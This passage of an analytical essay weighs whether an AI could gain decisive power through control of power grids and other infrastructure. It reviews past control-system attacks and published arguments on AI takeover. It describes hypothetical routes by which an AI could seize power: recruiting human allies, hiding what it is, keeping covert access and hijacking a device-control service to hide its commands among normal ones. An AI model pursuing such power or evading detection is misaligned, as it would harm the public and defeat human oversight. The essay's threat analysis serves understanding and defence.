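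By late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin. This could mean the danger is smaller than the tests suggest, or that attackers need time to adopt new tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes the second view. Its *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

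### What attacks on equipment have achieved

Getting into a network is only part of an attack on a physical process. People have attacked infrastructure through its control systems for more than 25 years, mostly without AI, and the effects have usually been short:

| Attack | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | About 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | Repeated interference for more than two months |
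| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's power cut off | About an hour |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed | Less than an hour |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating | Almost two days |
| Poland, December 2025 | Grid operators lost contact with wind and solar farms | No loss of power or heat |

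The attack in Poland hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes software designed to destroy data. The farms kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat.

The record is incomplete, however. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed only in August that the same campaign had hit a second heat and power plant, after an investigation of more than three months. CERT Polska blames the campaign on a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group. Other attacks may never have become public, particularly those that failed.

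One reason for the modest results is that an intruder who can change any value in a plant still has to know which values matter and how the process will respond. The Maroochy attacker knew this because he had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls. He interfered with the pumping stations dozens of times, and staff at first suspected faulty equipment. Stuxnet, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, also worked over a long period, but its makers apparently had the resources of a state and detailed knowledge of the site.

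AI will probably weaken this obstacle. A language model can read manuals and wiring lists much faster than a person, and the Monterrey attacker got useful industrial knowledge from a model without asking for it. A plant that depends on attackers not understanding it is therefore less safe than it was two years ago, although some knowledge, such as which valve sticks in cold weather, is hard to find in documents.

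Hard-wired protection doesn't have this weakness. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the control system displays, and no network message can change the spring. Electronic safety systems are less certain to work under attack. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, but the attackers had come close to disabling them.

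Manual fallback limits how long an outage lasts. In 2015, the Ukrainian companies sent crews to substations to close the breakers by hand, which worked well because the number of substations was manageable. Suppose a region has 40 crews and each needs 90 minutes per substation. If an attacker opens the breakers at 40 substations, the crews can restore them all in 90 minutes. If the attacker reaches 800, the work takes 30 hours, not counting time for sleep. An AI that could run hundreds of intrusions at once might therefore turn a brief disruption into a serious one, even without better techniques. Operators who had lost their manual skills would take longer still.

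Damage to equipment would be worse. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers in Kyiv had meant to cause physical damage when staff restored the power, but failed because of mistakes in their software that a better attacker might avoid. Replacing a large transformer can take well over a year, so if several failed together, the region could face power shortages long after the utility had removed the intruder.

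Even that would be lasting harm rather than lasting control. To run a grid against its owner's wishes, an intruder would have to keep its access while engineers searched for it, keep sending sensible commands as demand changed, and stop crews from disconnecting the remote controls. No known attack has come close. The premise is therefore false if it covers any command at all, but an AI without permission probably can't control equipment for long once people know it is there. With the premise narrowed in this way, the reassuring argument works only if decisive power requires lasting control.

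### Power through money, people and research

Few presidents or generals could operate a substation, but they have great power over people and give instructions to those who can. An AI might do the same, and writers who worry about AI takeover mostly describe AI gaining power this way.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much more capable than people. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even without permission to control industrial equipment, the copies could make money, do research, break into computers and recruit human allies. Those allies could rent servers and buy buildings, so the authorities would see ordinary private property.

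In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith is more cautious about the last step, and treats whether power-seeking AI systems would gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone permanently as a separate question. Carlsmith put the chance at 40%, supposing that such systems existed and were already seeking power in harmful ways. The ways of gaining power discussed in the report include hacking, persuasion, money and new technology, so infrastructure is only one possibility.

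Critics doubt that these routes are enough to support the argument. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) points out that people working with obedient AI tools might be about as capable as independent AI agents. It also notes that people tend to deal with those they trust, which would put an untrustworthy AI at a disadvantage. The point about trust is good, but it applies less if the AI hides what it is or has behaved well for years. Research also needs laboratories and factories. An AI could hire a company to make something without controlling any machines itself, though the company might ask what the product was for.

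Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would be very difficult. According to The Sociable, RAND's research found that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective and be able to integrate with key physical systems, survive without human maintainers, and persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection.

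Two of those requirements support the claim that power depends on equipment. But they are requirements for extinction, which is harder to achieve than control. An AI that wanted power over living people could leave the maintenance to them and wouldn't have to survive without them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a break-in or a sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces that labour, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI system ever disobeys an order. For example, a grid company with 300 operators has to consider their views because they could strike or refuse an unlawful order to cut off a city. If software did their work, the company could ignore them.

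Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether people would lose influence in this way if each AI system reliably did what its user intended. People could ask their AI systems to warn them of the loss and help them prevent it. This reply is strong for people who own capable AI systems and enough property to bargain with, but weaker for someone whose only bargaining power came from a job. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition could push each company to hand over decisions to AI even if most people would prefer that none did.

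On the whole, the claim that decisive power requires commanding equipment is too strong, because money and persuasion could give an AI much of the same power through other people. In the gradual case, owners also keep adding to the AI's sanctioned authority.

### An AI's own need for electricity

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, so an AI that wrecked the grid would soon stop working. Backup generators at data centres usually have fuel for a few days at most without deliveries. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a good reason to keep the grid running, and carrying out a threat to black out a whole country would also endanger the AI itself.

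An AI can buy electricity like any other customer, so it doesn't have to control the grid to get it. A server with eight AI processors draws about 10 kW, which costs $24 a day at 10 cents per kWh. Electricity for a 100 MW data centre would cost about $53 million a year at $60 per MWh. These are ordinary commercial bills that the AI's owner or allies could pay.

A customer can be disconnected, though, which is probably the best remaining argument that equipment matters. As long as people run power stations, repair lines and deliver fuel, they can cut off an AI that they agree is dangerous. An AI could not hold power permanently without either their cooperation or a way to replace them. This dependence protects people less if they can't tell which data centres to disconnect, or if hospitals and banks rely on the same computers. People could still disconnect the computers in that case, but doing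 so might cause more harm than anyone was willing to accept.

### A lasting permission and a single break-in

Sanctioned authority and the ability to break in are different dangers, as two hypothetical AI systems show. Both operate in a region with an average load of 20,000 MW. One has lasting permission to control 5% of that load, or 1,000 MW, through car chargers, water heaters and batteries. The other has no permission but can break into a control room once and cut off 3,000 MW, which crews take six hours to restore.

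| | Lasting permission | Single break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Until the owner withdraws it | Hours, unless the intruder keeps hidden access |
| Detection | Difficult, since bad commands can resemble normal ones | Almost certain once customers lose power |
| Reach | 1,000 MW, within set limits | Whatever that control room can switch |
| Reversibility | Minutes, if the devices have a working fallback | Hours, or more than a year if large equipment fails |

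The break-in is much more dangerous as a single event, because a hospital without power for six hours may lose patients, whereas charging a car at 3 a.m. instead of 1 a.m. hardly matters. Comparing the amounts of energy involved understates this danger. Over a year, the permitted system controls about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, while the break-in interrupts 18,000, or about 0.2% as much.

The permitted system could also cause a sudden emergency by switching on all 1,000 MW at once, unless the devices themselves spread the change over time, as British home chargers must. The limit on how fast the load can change matters more for this danger than the 5%.

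A single break-in is a poor source of lasting power. An AI could threaten to cause a blackout, but people might not believe it, and proving that it could would use up its only chance. After the blackout, the owner would search every computer and might disconnect the control room entirely. An AI with permission to control the grid could gain influence without threatening anyone, by slightly favouring one group of customers for years or by becoming so useful that the region depended on it.

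Once a region depends on the AI, permission is harder to withdraw than the table suggests. An owner can switch the software off in minutes, but if the region has closed 1,000 MW of power stations because flexible devices made them unnecessary, building replacements may take years. Until then, switching off the AI could cause shortages on cold evenings.

A break-in can also come to resemble sanctioned control, because an intruder who does nothing visible may keep access for a long time. The intruders in Ukraine had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months before they cut the power. Owners can't assume they would notice an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that government testers gained high-level control of the networks of two infrastructure organisations, and only one detected and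 contained the initial intrusion.

An intruder could also break into the service that runs the 1,000 MW of devices. It would then have the permissions that the owners had granted, software already set up for how each device behaves, and a stream of normal commands to hide its own among. The obstacles that kept past attacks short would mostly disappear. Sanctioned control therefore still matters if an AI can break in, because an intruder can take over any permission that owners grant to software.
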